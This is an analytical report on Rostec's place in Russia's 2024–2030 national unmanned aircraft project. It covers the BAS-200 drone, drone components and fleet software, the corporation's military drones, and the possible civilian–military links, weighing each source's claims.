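# Rostec and Russia's national project on unmanned aircraft systems, 2024–2030

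## How the national project began and where Rostec stood in January 2024

"Unmanned Aircraft Systems" is a Russian state programme to build a domestic civilian drone industry. It began on 1 January 2024 and runs to 2030. An unmanned aircraft system (BAS in Russian) is a drone together with its ground control station, communications and payload. Rostec, a state corporation that owns much of Russia's defence and aircraft industry, is one of the programme's participants. It makes civilian drones, components and software, and also supplies drones for Russia's war in Ukraine. The programme's production targets apply to the whole country, not to individual manufacturers such as Rostec.

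### Rostec and its drone makers

Sergey Chemezov runs Rostec, which was founded in 2007 and mostly owns other companies. Its holding companies each group the factories and design bureaus of one branch of industry, such as helicopters or electronics, and these enterprises do the engineering. In an April 2024 press release, *Ростех и «АЭРОНЕКСТ» будут совместно развивать беспилотные авиационные технологии в России*, Rostec said it had more than 800 research and production organisations in 60 regions and 2022 revenue above 2.1 trillion roubles, 44.5% of it from civilian products.

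That balance has since shifted considerably. *Rostec's revenue up by 25% in 2025 to over $6.1 bln*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS, gives total revenue for 2025 as over 4.5 trillion roubles, of which about 1.12 trillion, or roughly a quarter, came from civilian sales. Without adjusting for inflation, civilian revenue grew slightly in those three years, while the rest nearly tripled.

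Several Rostec holdings make drones or drone parts. Rostec's April 2024 release listed the United Aircraft Corporation, Kalashnikov, Ruselectronics, Russian Helicopters and the optics holding Shvabe, "and others". The list doesn't name KRET, Rostec's avionics and electronic warfare holding, but "others" could include it. Russian Helicopters builds whole aircraft, including the BAS-200 helicopter drone. Ruselectronics supplies components. Rostec's *Ростех освоил серийное производство ключевых узлов для беспилотников* (2025), released in January, announced production of navigation modules that fix a drone's position from mobile-phone base stations as well as satellites. A smaller subsidiary, Azimut, writes software for managing drone traffic.

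Rostec may not control Kalashnikov. In February 2018 it sold 26% of the company to Alexey Krivoruchko, then Kalashnikov's general director, and his firm Transkomplektholding for more than 1.5 billion roubles. According to Rostec's *Interest of Private Investors in Kalashnikov's Capital Increased to 75%* (2018), the sale left the corporation with 25% plus one share, a blocking minority that is enough to veto the largest decisions but not to run the business. That figure was almost six years old when the national project began, and the stake may have changed since.

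Rostec nonetheless counts Kalashnikov among its own companies. Ukrainian military intelligence also called the concern a Rostec holding when it published data on 39 Kalashnikov enterprises in February 2026, according to ArmyInform's *DIU publishes data on 39 enterprises belonging to the Russian Kalashnikov Concern* (2026). Neither classification is evidence of who holds the shares.

### From a presidential mandate to a programme

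The civilian project grew out of a wartime effort to increase drone production. Janes' *Ukraine conflict* traces the acceleration of Russian production to a mandate Vladimir Putin issued in December 2022. A list of 28 instructions followed, including orders for serial production of drones and their components. The industry was poorly equipped to carry them out. *Russian Military Drones* (2023), from the American foreign-policy institute FPRI, reports that it had lost significant parts of its pre-2022 supply chains and was short of money, technology and skilled people.

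Andrei Belousov, then first deputy prime minister and since May 2024 defence minister, led the planning. In February 2023, in TASS's *Key official weighs in on building up Russia’s drone industry*, he argued that the state had to "open the sky" to drones by changing the rules and building tools to track and manage their flights. Two months later, he planned to agree the project with the finance ministry by 1 July and have it approved by 1 September, according to Interfax's *Russian national project for drones to be finalized by July 1* (2023). The government adopted a strategy for unmanned aviation in June but did not back the project itself until the end of December, about four months late.

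Russia uses national projects to turn broad goals into funded work. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, places them at the bottom of three layers. Presidential decrees set the goals, sector strategies turn them into priorities, and national projects attach budgets, deadlines, performance indicators and named officials. One official oversees each project and answers directly to the president. According to CSIS, the drone project covers civilian sectors and dual-use sectors, whose products have both civilian and military uses.

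### The launch figures

Belousov told TASS in January 2024 that Russia would make 32,500 civilian drones a year by 2030, not counting educational ones, and that Russian models would take 70% of the market (Fornusek, 2024, *Russian official*). He called the output target "almost three times higher" than current production. The Financial Express' *Russia to produce over 32,000 drones each year by 2030* carries the same comparison from Reuters, so it is unlikely to be one outlet's error.

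If the target of 32,500 drones is "almost three times" the starting level, that level was about 11,000. TASS, citing incomplete data from the industry ministry, put 2023 output at about 6,000, which would make the target more than five times the starting level. A rough cross-check supports the lower number. In April 2023 Belousov estimated the Russian market at around 32,000 drones a year, and the ministry later put the domestic share at about 24%, a figure repeated in *On September 24, a postage stamp dedicated to unmanned aviation systems*, from the state stamp publisher Rusmarka. Multiplying the two gives fewer than 8,000 drones. This is weak evidence because the years don't match and the definitions may not either, but the starting level implied by "almost three times" looks too high.

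The target was close to earlier plans. In April 2023, Belousov had already promised 18,000 drones a year by late 2026, excluding those under one kilogram (TASS, *Russia plans to produce 18,000 drones annually by late 2026*). If output then rose by the same amount each year to reach 32,500 in 2030, the total for 2027–2030 would be about 108,000. The government's 2023 strategy set a target of 105,500 for that period, according to *Дайджест* (2025), a digest of official targets and subsidy rules by the Moscow consultancy Strategy Partners.

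The 70% share is harder to interpret. The same set of targets puts total Russian demand for 2027–2030 at 684,500 drones, and 105,500 is only about 15% of that. Either the 70% refers to a narrower market or it was measured in something other than units. Belousov's wording, "the market for these kinds of models", suggests a narrower market that excludes educational drones.

DroneXL's *Major Increase in UAV Production by 2030* (2024), citing Reuters, reports planned spending of 696 billion roubles, then worth $7.66 billion. Belousov gave a figure of 700 billion. Either figure averages about 100 billion roubles a year over seven years, which agrees with the average of €1 billion a year in the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is committed to advancing drone technology*.

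Putin said in September 2024 that the armed forces had received about 140,000 drones of various types in 2023, according to China Daily's *Russia to increase drone production 10-fold in 2024, says Putin* (2024). The civilian target for 2030 is less than a quarter of that number.

### How five subprojects would produce more drones

The project has five federal subprojects, which cover demand, standardised mass production, infrastructure and certification, personnel, and advanced technology. Each addresses a different obstacle that could keep a Russian company from building drones or from making more than a few.

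Belousov put demand first, since a manufacturer will not equip a production line without buyers. The most direct way for the state to create demand is to buy the aircraft itself. According to TASS, Belousov told a meeting chaired by Putin in April 2023 that state orders would reach about 200 billion roubles by 2030. The order for 2023 was 4.4 billion, with around 92 billion agreed for 2024–2026.

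The state helps private buyers by repaying manufacturers for the discounts they give, under rules that Strategy Partners summarised in October 2025. The limit is 20% of the price, up to 160,000 roubles, for drones of 0.25 to 4 kg, and it rises to 40%, up to 2 million roubles, for those of 30 to 500 kg. A buyer can therefore get the full 40% only on a drone that costs 5 million roubles or less.

A separate subsidy covers part of the cost of each flight hour. For a helicopter-type drone of up to 500 kg, the class of the BAS-200, the maximum is 60,000 roubles an hour, so the subsidy for about 33 hours at the top rate equals the largest possible purchase discount. Operators of big helicopter drones can therefore gain more from the flight subsidy than from the discount. Neither subsidy applies to state or municipal contracts, which stops the government from paying twice for the same drone.

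Standardised mass production is meant to reduce costs, because firms that build to common types and sizes can share components and run longer production series. The main physical investment is a network of 48 research and production centres across Russia by 2030, for designing, testing and serially producing drones. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service describes them as sites with shared laboratories, production equipment and support staff. A small firm could then test a prototype without buying its own test stand. The Estonian service also expects the centres to help the state gain control over production capacity, specialists and the resulting technology. That is an intelligence assessment of intent, and sharing equipment would make commercial sense even without that aim.

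The money for the centres goes to regions. In March 2025, Business Magazine (2025) reported that seven regions that had won a competition, including Tula, Perm and Nizhny Novgorod, would share more than 4 billion roubles that year. According to Strategy Partners, companies that become residents of a centre can apply for separate support of up to 30 million roubles for a prototype, 70 million for a pre-production model and 300 million for serial production.

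Component makers can also get a grant of up to 100 million roubles for each item on a priority list. Within four years of finishing the work, they must show at least two roubles of revenue for every rouble of grant.

Infrastructure and certification are meant to let existing drones work legally and safely. UAS Vision's *Russian Government Approves Strategy for Development of Unmanned Aircraft Until 2030* (2023) lists airfields, heliports and drone ports among the facilities in the strategy behind the project. Certification is expensive for larger aircraft, so the state offers grants of up to 150 million roubles for a drone of 30 to 500 kg and up to 250 million for a heavier one. Recipients must obtain a type certificate, the official approval of the design, within 24 months. In October 2025 Strategy Partners expected a selection round for these grants in 2026. The strategy's goal was 22 certified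 systems by the end of 2026 and 30 by 2030.

The personnel subproject supports drone production mostly indirectly, because more people who can fly and repair drones should mean more organisations willing to buy them. Some trainees would design and assemble drones, but according to CSIS most of the nearly one million specialists Russia expects to need by 2030 would be operators, technicians and other applied staff. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service also describes a plan to bring drone-related teaching into 75% of Russian schools and a national electronic database of the sector's experts.

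Advanced technology takes the longest to affect output. www1.ru's *New drones and technologies for them should be created in Russia* (2023), citing the newspaper Vedomosti, put the planned budget for this work at 49 billion roubles to 2030, including 4.6 billion for 2024. The work includes power plants, airframe materials, batteries, navigation and 5G links. The fund of the National Technology Initiative (NTI), a state innovation programme, runs the grant competition, according to NTI's *Навигатор возможностей отрасли БАС* (2025).

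This subproject's 49 billion is about 7% of the reported total, which seems little for the problem it addresses. The Estonian service found that Russian producers still relied on imported electronics, motors and engines for which they had no domestic alternative. Without domestic replacements, the other four subprojects could increase the number of drones assembled in Russia while leaving the country just as dependent on foreign parts.

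### Rostec's place in the project

For now, Rostec is best described as a participant in the project. No official document known so far names it as an executor, a designated recipient of the project's orders or subsidies, or a member of its governing body. The project's passport, which lists its responsible bodies, could still show otherwise.

The limited evidence fits that description. The subsidy rules in the Strategy Partners digest are open to Russian companies that meet the conditions. Rostec's subsidiaries can presumably apply on the same terms as other companies, but the digest does not mention Rostec by name. Rozouvan's *Russia steps up long-term domestic UAV production says Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service* puts the number of Russian companies in the sector at more than 400.

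Rostec's *Annual Report 2017* (2018) records that Denis Manturov, then industry minister, chaired the corporation's supervisory board in 2018. His ministry later helped to plan the drone project. These ties may well have given Rostec influence, but they did not give it a formal role in the project.

The clearest sign of where Rostec stood is an agreement it signed three months after the launch. On 2 April 2024, Maxim Vybornykh, a deputy head of Rostec, and Gleb Babintsev, general director of Aeronext, agreed to cooperate on drone technology. Aeronext is an industry association with more than 70 members, including developers, operators and educational organisations. The agreement covers the development and production of unmanned aircraft systems, their components, infrastructure and software. It also covers technical standards and joint proposals for changing the laws that govern the industry.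 Rostec's announcement doesn't give a budget, a number of drones or a deadline.

In the announcement, the partners undertook to prepare proposals for including Russian unmanned systems in national projects and import-substitution programmes, which suggests that Rostec was seeking a larger share of state programmes rather than running them. The announcement also describes Aeronext, not Rostec, as represented on the project's government commission, which Belousov then chaired. If Rostec had held its own seat, it would have had good reason to mention it in the same paragraph.

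## Rostec's civilian drones, components and software, 2021–2026

When the national project began, Rostec already had a certified civilian drone, the BAS-200 unmanned helicopter. Since then it has announced drone components and fleet management software. It has published many specifications for these products but very few figures for units made or sold.

### The BAS-200 from air show to certificate

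Russian Helicopters presented the BAS-200 in July 2021 at MAKS, Russia's main air show. The company billed it as the first drone in the show's flight programme, in a press release published by HeliHub as *BAS-200 of Russian Helicopters was the first ever UAV at MAKS-2021* (2021). The BAS-200 is 3.9 metres long, has a maximum take-off weight of 200 kg, carries up to 50 kg and flies for up to four hours at up to 160 km/h. Russian Helicopters (2021) proposed it for monitoring, cargo delivery, search and rescue, and farm work.

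One BAS-200 "system" consists of two helicopters, a ground control station and a transport container, so each system counted in output figures represents two aircraft. An operator can fly the drone up to 100 km from the station, or up to 400 km if a second station takes over control. Rostec also lists geological exploration among the drone's uses. It can carry a gravimeter or a magnetometer to detect small changes in gravity or magnetism caused by the rock below.

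Demonstration flights for possible customers began in late 2021. Russian Helicopters ran tests for the oil company Gazprom Neft, the subsoil agency Rosnedra and Russian Post, according to Air Recognition. The first certification flight followed in June 2022 and lasted 11 minutes, at a height of 100 metres and a speed of 60 km/h, according to Rostec's *Russian Helicopters has Started the Certification Flight Tests of BAS-200* (2022). In August, Rostec (2022) said the tests had shown the drone to be more economical than manned aircraft for some specialised tasks, but it gave no cost figures. By then, the stated ceiling had fallen from 3,900 to 3,500 metres.

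Rosaviatsiya, the civil aviation regulator, issued the type certificate before the end of 2022. Interfax's *Subdivision formed in Russian aviation registry for certifying drones* reports that the regulator had received seven applications for drone type certificates by March 2023 and was working on wider operating conditions for the BAS-200 so that Russian Post and others could use it. www1.ru's *Росавиация выдала третий сертификат на российский БПЛА ИД-100А* (2024) lists the BAS-200 and the S-80 farm drone as the two designs certified before the ID-100A, a heavy agricultural drone. www1.ru's *Russia to Increase Production of "BAS S 80 Agro" Agrodrones* (2026) calls the S-80 the first certified helicopter-type drone, but the regulator's 2023 statement contradicts this, so the BAS-200 was almost certainly certified first.

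An airworthiness certificate, unlike a type certificate, clears a specific aircraft to fly in shared airspace. Russian Aviation's *First airworthiness certificate issued for heavy drone in Russia* (2024) reports that in December 2024 Rosaviatsiya gave its first airworthiness certificate for a rotary-wing drone over 30 kg to the VT-440m, made by the St Petersburg company Radar MMS. If so, no BAS-200 had one then, about two years after its design was approved. Routine commercial service before 2025 therefore looks unlikely, although individual aircraft could have flown under other rules, as the test aircraft did on the register of experimental aviation.

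### How many BAS-200s Rostec has made

There is no public figure for how many BAS-200s Rostec has completed, sold or put into civilian service. Rostec announced serial production at its Kumertau plant in Bashkortostan, a region in the southern Urals, without saying how many it would make. It said many regions had shown interest. The nearest thing to an official number is a plan to produce 10 systems, which would be 20 helicopters, at Kumertau in 2024. The plan appears in a headline carried by www1.ru's *Вертолёты-беспилотники БАС-200 будут сопровождать ледоколы в Арктике* (2024).

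Customs records provide the only actual unit count. According to Buro's investigation *Minsk factory’s hidden role in building Russia’s war drones*, the Belarusian company KB Unmanned Helicopters sent 28 unmanned helicopters and 10 control stations, together worth more than $16 million, to Kumertau after the BAS-200 passed its tests. Vladimir Chudakov, its founder and chief designer, told Buro that the company had sold the technology to the Russians, helped certify the aircraft and then supplied kits for the Kumertau plant to assemble.

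Rostec calls the BAS-200 "domestically made" and credits its own Mil and Kamov design centre with developing it, but Buro traces it to a Belarusian helicopter, the Eye Sky. The centre may have done substantial work on the Russian version. Even so, given Chudakov's account and the customs records, it is hard to count the early aircraft as a success for localisation, the replacement of imported drones and parts with Russian ones. The 10 control stations also match the 10 systems in the 2024 plan, so most of that plan may have consisted of assembling Belarusian kits, although the match could be a coincidence.

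The records list what entered the plant but not who received the finished helicopters. Not all the helicopters can be counted as civilian, because Chemezov told Putin in August 2023 that Rostec would also use the BAS-200 in the war. According to Interfax (2023), he said at the same meeting that Yakutia, in Siberia, was "ready" to sign a contract for mail delivery after tests beyond the Arctic Circle in December 2022. No signed contract or regular mail service has come to light.

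Price may be part of the problem. The customs value works out at about $570,000 per helicopter, or roughly 52 million roubles at the early 2024 exchange rate, including its share of the control stations and containers. The project's purchase discount for a drone of this weight is capped at 2 million roubles, about 4% of that value, which is unlikely to persuade many buyers.

### Plans for larger unmanned helicopters

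At an Arctic forum in December 2024, Russian Helicopters suggested that BAS-200s could accompany icebreakers, scouting the ice and carrying cargo. Its representative said the drone had already taken off from ships' decks. Rostec said at the same forum that the BAS-200's automatic control system and avionics could help to convert any helicopter in the holding's range into a drone, according to www1.ru's *Ka-226T, Ansat, Mi-8*.

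The automatic control system keeps the helicopter stable and on course in place of a pilot. If engineers reused it, they would not have to design a new airframe or a new control system. They would still have to adapt it to a much heavier machine, and the converted helicopter would presumably need its own certification. Rostec described this as research on the developer's own initiative and announced no customer or finished conversion. In September 2026, AEX.RU's *В России успешно реализовали устройство для управления вертолетами Ми-2 и Ми-8* (2026) reported that a design bureau called Aviastroitel had patented and built a device for flying Mi-2 and Mi-8 helicopters without a pilot. Rostec's claim also covers the Mi-8, so another developer may have built a system for that model first.

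Rostec also has a larger purpose-built design, the BAS-750. It exhibited the aircraft in August 2022 as a 750 kg helicopter able to carry 200 kg and fly for up to six hours (Rostec, 2022). Bashkortostan's government signed an agreement with the Belarusian company KB Unmanned Helicopters in June 2023 to produce it in Russia, but Chudakov later told Buro that there was no current cooperation on the aircraft. In August 2024 TASS reported that Gorizont, a company in Rostov-on-Don, also had agreements with KB Unmanned Helicopters and provisionally planned to start making unmanned helicopters in the second quarter of 2025.

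### Components

Rostec's parts business could matter more to the national project than its aircraft, because other Russian drone makers still rely on imported parts. In January 2025 Ruselectronics started serial production of motor controllers as well as its navigation modules.

Mobile phone masts stay in one place, so the navigation module can use them as reference points alongside satellites. Rostec says this improves accuracy. It should also help where the satellite signal is blocked or jammed, but only if there is mobile coverage. That requirement is a real limit in the remote northern areas where Rostec wants to sell the BAS-200. A small barometer in the module measures height to within 10 cm.

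The motor controllers regulate the power that goes to a drone's motors. An older version suits drones that carry up to 10 kg, and the new one suits drones that carry up to 25 kg. The upgrade raised maximum power from 850 watts to 4 kilowatts. Ruselectronics had also finished developing a small-drone flight controller, which reads the sensors and keeps the aircraft steady. It has triple backup for its main sensors and telemetry. Rostec did not say that it was in production.

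These parts would replace imported satellite receivers, motor controllers and flight controllers, though Rostec did not name any specific foreign products. It said that its new units had no Russian equivalent and that buying them would spare customers complicated supply chains. Both claims are plausible, but without prices, output figures or named buyers, it is impossible to tell whether drone makers have switched.

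In September 2025 www1.ru reported that Chemezov, when asked about making drone engines in Russia, said, "We are already doing it." He added that mass production was under way but gave no models or quantities. The Russian word for engine, *dvigatel*, covers both combustion engines and electric motors, so it isn't clear which import he meant.

A later announcement makes electric motors the more likely reading, at least for civilian drones. In June 2026 the technology news site CNews reported that the industry ministry had added the Geoscan 701, a fixed-wing drone, to its register of Russian industrial products. CNews described it as the first serial drone on the register with a Russian combustion engine, which came from TEMZ, a company in Orenburg. If Rostec was already mass-producing combustion engines nine months earlier, they had not yet appeared in a serial drone on that register, though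 they may have gone into military aircraft.

The evidence for Rostec's electric motors is firmer. Аргументы и Факты's *«Ростех» создал 8 новых моделей электродвигателей для беспилотников* (2026) reported in November that KRET, the avionics holding, had developed eight new compact motors for drones and robots, bringing its range to 22 models. A wide range is useful because a motor has to suit the drone's weight and propellers. But the number of models does not show whether KRET makes them in large production runs or has made only a handful of samples of each.

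In March 2025 Rostec signed an agreement with Skoltech, a technological university in Moscow, to develop civilian products together. Skoltech (2025) put unmanned systems first in a list of priorities that also included biotechnology and photonics. The agreement covers research and training, but Skoltech didn't announce a specific drone, budget or deadline.

### STAR-BAS

STAR-BAS is a program for managing fleets of civilian drones. Rostec's subsidiary RT-Project Technologies announced it in June 2026 with the software company Tsifroport. Its head, Vasily Zuikov, said that 99% of drone operators still tracked their aircraft in Excel or on paper. He gave no source for the figure, which also helps promote the program.

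The program keeps a digital passport for each drone and uses the drone's actual flight hours and the maintenance rules to calculate when the next service is due. It also analyses failures according to who made the part or drone, and keeps statistics on individual pilots. Operators can see which models break down most often and order spare parts before they run out.

Rostec says an AI module predicts component failures two to three weeks in advance, but it has not explained the method in any detail. Systems of this kind usually learn which patterns of use and wear preceded past failures, then flag parts that show the same patterns. They need many recorded failures to do this well. Rostec's trial covered 50 drones of five types, an average of 10 per type, which seems a small sample for predicting when a particular part will fail. In its announcements, Rostec doesn't say how often the module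 raised false alarms or missed failures.

The claimed reduction in downtime has also changed. In June Zuikov said that STAR-BAS reduced downtime by 60%. In August Rostec claimed a 20–30% reduction in unplanned downtime. Both could be true only if planned downtime fell by more than 60%, which is a lot to expect from better scheduling. The August figure is more believable, though it also comes from the seller.

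Use was still small. Rostec planned to have about 50 aircraft on the platform in 2026, no more than in the original trial, partly through trial subscriptions offered with drones made by Turing Flying Machines. In August STAR-BAS entered the official register of Russian software, which allows state customers to use it. Registration confirms that the program is Russian but does not show that its predictions work. The August announcement also described Tsifroport as the developer and Rostec's subsidiary as its supporter, giving the subsidiary a smaller role than the joint development announced in June.

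### Rostec compared with other civilian makers

Rostec does not appear to lead the civilian drone market by number of aircraft. AEX.RU's *За время действия нацпроекта по БАС было произведено почти 46 тыс. гражданских* (2026) reports the industry minister's figure of almost 46,000 civilian drones made in Russia since the project began. The 28 helicopters in the customs records would be less than 0.1% of that total, even if all of them counted towards it. Other Rostec companies may have added more, but there is no published civilian total for the corporation.

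Transport of the Future had built 300 S-80 drones by the end of 2025 and planned another 500 for 2026. The S-80 carries up to 40 kg, not much less than the BAS-200. But it flies only up to 3 km and is used to spray fields or spread fertiliser and seed, so the two aircraft rarely compete for the same work. The S-80 does show that a Russian company could find customers for hundreds of fairly large drones if they did a common job.

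Geoscan works mostly with smaller aircraft. A headline in the December 2024 www1.ru coverage reported its plan to move production of educational drones to the Rudnevo industrial park, with up to 50,000 expected a year. This was a forecast, and the national target excludes educational drones, but Rostec has announced nothing close to that volume for the civilian market. Geoscan is also preparing to export. CNews' *Беспилотник «Геоскан 201» получил сертификат «Сделано в России» от РЭЦ* (2026) reported in July that the company's Geoscan 201 had received a "Made in Russia" certificate from the Russian Export Centre. The certificate helps with marketing but does not show that anyone abroad has bought the drone.

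Rostec has a stronger position in heavier drones, but it has competitors there too. The ID-100A weighs 640 kg at take-off and the VT-440m 500 kg, both well above the BAS-200. Radar MMS planned to obtain airworthiness certificates for six more rotary-wing drones in 2025.

Aeromax's similarly named B-200 is a more direct rival. The 200 refers to its cargo capacity in kilograms, which is four times the BAS-200's payload. CNews' *«Аэромакс» начал летно-конструкторские испытания беспилотного вертолета В-200* (2026) reported on 5 June that flight tests had begun and gave a delivery range of 300 km. On the same day, Aeromax's marketing director told TASS that the tests were nearly complete, that the first three aircraft were under contract and that the launch would be in August. Three aircraft is a small number, and they may not be delivered, but the contracted sales are a more definite commercial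 result than the interest Rostec has reported in the BAS-200. Aeromax also operates its own drones for customers across Russia, so it can sell flights to organisations that don't want to buy an aircraft.

It is plausible but hard to prove that Rostec mainly supplies parts. Aeromax says that most of the B-200's components, including its electronics and control systems, are Russian, but it makes navigation and onboard equipment itself. Rostec may supply some of the rest, although neither company has said so.

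## Rostec's military drones and their links to the civilian project, 2023–2026

Rostec's military drone production was expanding before the national project began. According to Janes, Vladimir Putin ordered an increase in output of the Lancet and the KUB in June 2023. Both are loitering munitions, drones that wait over an area and destroy themselves when they strike a target. TASS reported that in the same month he told the government to consider regional centres that would help drone makers with engineering, testing, production and preparation for certification. That instruction was part of the planning for the national project.

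### Rostec's military drones

Kalashnikov responded within weeks. By mid-July it had announced a new division to multiply its drone output, and a new factory was ready to meet demand for the Lancet, according to Defensemirror's *Russia Hugely Accelerating Drone Production* (2023). In August Putin raised the subject again with Chemezov. Sputnik's *Putin Praises Russia's Drone Power, Urges Rostec to Ramp Up Production* (2023) quotes Putin as saying the manufacturers had promised to make more. Chemezov replied that Rostec was working on it. Free Russia Forum's *Putin demanded more weapons after increasing military budget to $100 billion* (2023) reports that Chemezov described the KUB and Lancet as products of Kalashnikov enterprises within Rostec.

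Rostec describes the Lancet as its own drone, but its ownership of the drone's maker, ZALA Aero, is less clear. CSIS calls ZALA Aero "structurally linked" to Kalashnikov, in which Rostec's last known stake was a blocking minority.

Neither company has published output figures that would show whether the order worked. CSIS puts Lancet launches in September 2025 at roughly 400, against about 2,200 for the Molniya-2, a much cheaper strike drone made outside Rostec. Two months earlier, the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update* (2025) had concluded that Russia had yet to scale up its use of the Lancet. Launches are an imperfect guide to production because the army may be building up stocks. The Lancet also looks less marginal by cost than by number of launches. At CSIS's estimate of $50,000 each, 400 Lancets cost about $20 million, while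 2,200 Molniyas cost at most $11 million.

In November 2025 Rostec said its enterprises had developed and increased serial production of ten types of drone for reconnaissance and strike missions. www1.ru's *Rostec Increased Production of High-Tech UAVs*, citing TASS, names Kalashnikov's KUB and its Skat 350M reconnaissance drone, as well as the Granat-4, a small quadcopter and interceptor drones from the optics holding Shvabe. Rostec gave no unit numbers, so the increase could be a few dozen drones for one type and thousands for another.

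In October 2026 a Rostec representative said the corporation had several projects for strike drones with the characteristics of cruise missiles and might present them in 2027. According to Vesti, the representative said that every new drone used AI but did not explain what the AI would do. CNews ran the story under a headline about Russia preparing to produce such drones, but the representative had mentioned only a possible presentation, which could come years before serial production.

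Vedomosti reported in November 2026 that Rostec was fulfilling the state defence order almost completely and delivering some products early. The order covers all kinds of weapons and its size is secret, so the number of drones cannot be worked out from the completion rate.

### Military output across Russia

Putin's often-repeated figure of 1.4 million drones was a plan for 2024. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Aircraft Output More Than Doubles as Drone Production Surges* (2026) reports it as a plan, while ThePrint's *Russia's aircraft production booms as Putin bets on drone war* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports it as drones already produced. The figure matches Putin's September 2024 promise of nearly ten times the 140,000 drones delivered in 2023. In April 2025, he said the forces had received more than 1.5 million drones in 2024 and still did not have enough, according to Reuters' *Putin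 says Russia delivered over 1.5M drones to zone of Ukrainian conflict*.

Most of these were probably FPV drones, small and cheap aircraft that a pilot flies through an onboard camera. Defence minister Andrei Belousov said in July 2024 that Russia was making nearly 4,000 of them a day, equivalent to about 1.46 million a year. According to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service, the defence ministry's goal was 100,000 drones of all kinds a month by the end of 2024, and it was unclear whether Russia had reached it. Yet Belousov's figure for FPV drones alone works out at about 120,000 a month, five months before the deadline. The goal may have been out of date, or Belousov may have quoted an unusually high day's output.

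Output kept rising in 2025. The Moscow Times (2025), citing a Russian economic forecasting centre, put production in May at 1.6 times the monthly average for 2024. If Putin's figure of 1.5 million drones for 2024 is right, May's output was about 200,000.

On 8 May 2026, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones and 7.8 million drone warheads that year. *Russia deploying additional forces to counter Ukrainian UAVs* (Romanenko, 2026) traces the claim to a Ukrainian military intelligence report. These figures are an opponent's estimate of planned production. The FPV drone figure implies about 20,000 a day, five times Belousov's rate.

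Earlier Ukrainian estimates are hard to reconcile. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia aims to produce 2 million FPV drones in 2025* quotes an intelligence official who gave that target. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year* (2026), the Ukrainian General Staff said in April 2026 that the new plan was for more than 7 million, 3 million above the previous year's output. That puts 2025 output at about 4 million, double the earlier target. Russia may have made twice as many drones as it planned, or Ukraine may have revised its estimate.

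Russia's state statistics service reports rapid growth in aircraft output, manned and unmanned together, but does not publish absolute figures. Output was 117% higher in April 2026 than a year earlier, and 78% higher for January to April. If the months carry roughly equal weight, first-quarter growth was about 65%, close to the 2025 average of 68%, and April may have been unusual. Bloomberg attributes the growth largely to drones. This is plausible, since by one analyst's count Russian forces had received only 76 new fighter and strike aircraft of the main Sukhoi types since the start of the war.

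No published source gives Rostec's share of any figure in this series, and several of the best-known drones belong to other organisations. The Geran-2, the Russian version of Iran's Shahed-136, comes from the Alabuga special economic zone in Tatarstan. The similar Garpiya comes from a group of companies led by Almaz-Antey, a separate state defence concern that owns the Kupol plant in Izhevsk. Defence Blog's *Russia ramps up kamikaze drone production with Chinese help*, citing documents that Reuters reviewed, says Kupol made 2,000 Garpiyas in 2024 and expected to make more than 6,000 in 2025. CSIS also mentions Geran-2 assembly at Kupol, perhaps because the two drones are nearly identical.

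### Possible links between the civilian project and the war

The simplest transfer would be of a whole aircraft. Chemezov promised this with the BAS-200, but no public record confirms that the army received any. The evidence is better for Albatross, a company outside Rostec. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Alabuga SEZ Foreign Outreach and Student Exploitation Report* (2024) describes the M5, a drone that Albatross advertised for civilian use and built in the same building as Alabuga's Shaheds. Leaked documents and media reports indicate that some M5s were used in Russian combat operations.

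Military and civilian drones probably share components, but this is harder to document. Rostec says its military drones widely use domestic controllers and engines, and its subsidiaries offer motor controllers and motors to civilian drone makers. A factory that makes motors for civilian drones could presumably sell the same ones to a military customer with little extra work. But Rostec is not known to have identified any part used in both a civilian and a military model.

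The planned research and production centres have a documented political link to the military. Putin spoke about the 48 centres at a September 2024 meeting on special-purpose drones held by the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversees defence production, according to China Daily. The centres' test stands and production equipment would also be useful to military developers, and a company could switch between civilian and military work on the same site. We can only infer that this already happens, because there is no public record of a centre making drones for the army or of a Rostec company using a centre for military work.

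The best-documented link is through trained people. Military Times' *Behind attacks on Ukrainian cities Russia is building a drone empire* (2025) cites The Insider's interview with a 17-year-old drone instructor, who said that pupils were forbidden to mention the war as the reason for their projects, so they invented civilian uses. State defence contractors, including the nuclear corporation Rosatom, sponsor the competitions.

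CSIS traces the route further, to the Voin Centre, a state organisation that gives schoolchildren and students initial military training. The centre has more than 20 regional branches and planned to start a course for drone operators in 2026, after which graduates could sign contracts with the defence ministry. CSIS presents such programmes as a response to the shortage of technical staff that the national project identified. This shows that drone training for young people leads into the army, but not that the national project funds it. Even without that funding, someone who has learned to fly and repair a small quadcopter for survey work has many of the skills an FPV unit needs.

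Certification seems to be the weakest of the links between Rostec's military drones and the civilian project. According to CSIS, a draft update of Russia's drone strategy would use certification to hold domestic drones to standardised military and civilian requirements. Common requirements would make it easier for the army to buy a civilian model, but they are still only planned. Cheap strike drones presumably do not need a civilian type certificate. Certification flights for a larger aircraft such as the BAS-200 would at least give a military buyer evidence that it is reliable.

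In October 2026 the defence ministry announced a service that gives drone developers recorded combat data for training military neural networks. CNews reported that 40 companies had registered. The service checks that their results are complete and follow a common classification scheme, which should allow the ministry to combine work from different companies. CNews did not name Rostec or any of its subsidiaries among the users, though at least one of them has probably joined.

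Here the army passes information to industry, whereas outside analysts worry about transfer in the other direction. A company that serves both the military and civilian markets could apply the lessons to its civilian products if the ministry's security rules allow it.

The evidence that data or software has moved from civilian to military use mainly concerns ZALA. A Lancet operator mentioned an AI feature called "Ira" in an interview. CSIS then found software with a similar name, IRRA, in descriptions of ZALA's civilian drones, where it analyses footage of energy sites, fires and floods. CSIS concluded that the two were the same. This is plausible because a small developer has little reason to write everything twice, but the conclusion depends on the similarity of the names, and companies do reuse names for different products. The flight and failure records in Rostec's STAR-BAS could also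 interest the army, but no known evidence connects the program to military use.

### Two arguments that the project is dual-use

The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service argues that the national project probably has a military aim as well as economic ones. It believes Russia intends to copy China, where civilian programmes for new technology and production capacity also allow quick and cheap transfers to the armed forces. It points to the project's inclusion of private companies in a state-led system. It also cites the planned database of drone experts, because Russia's defence industry already uses such databases to find critical staff and assign them where the state wants them.

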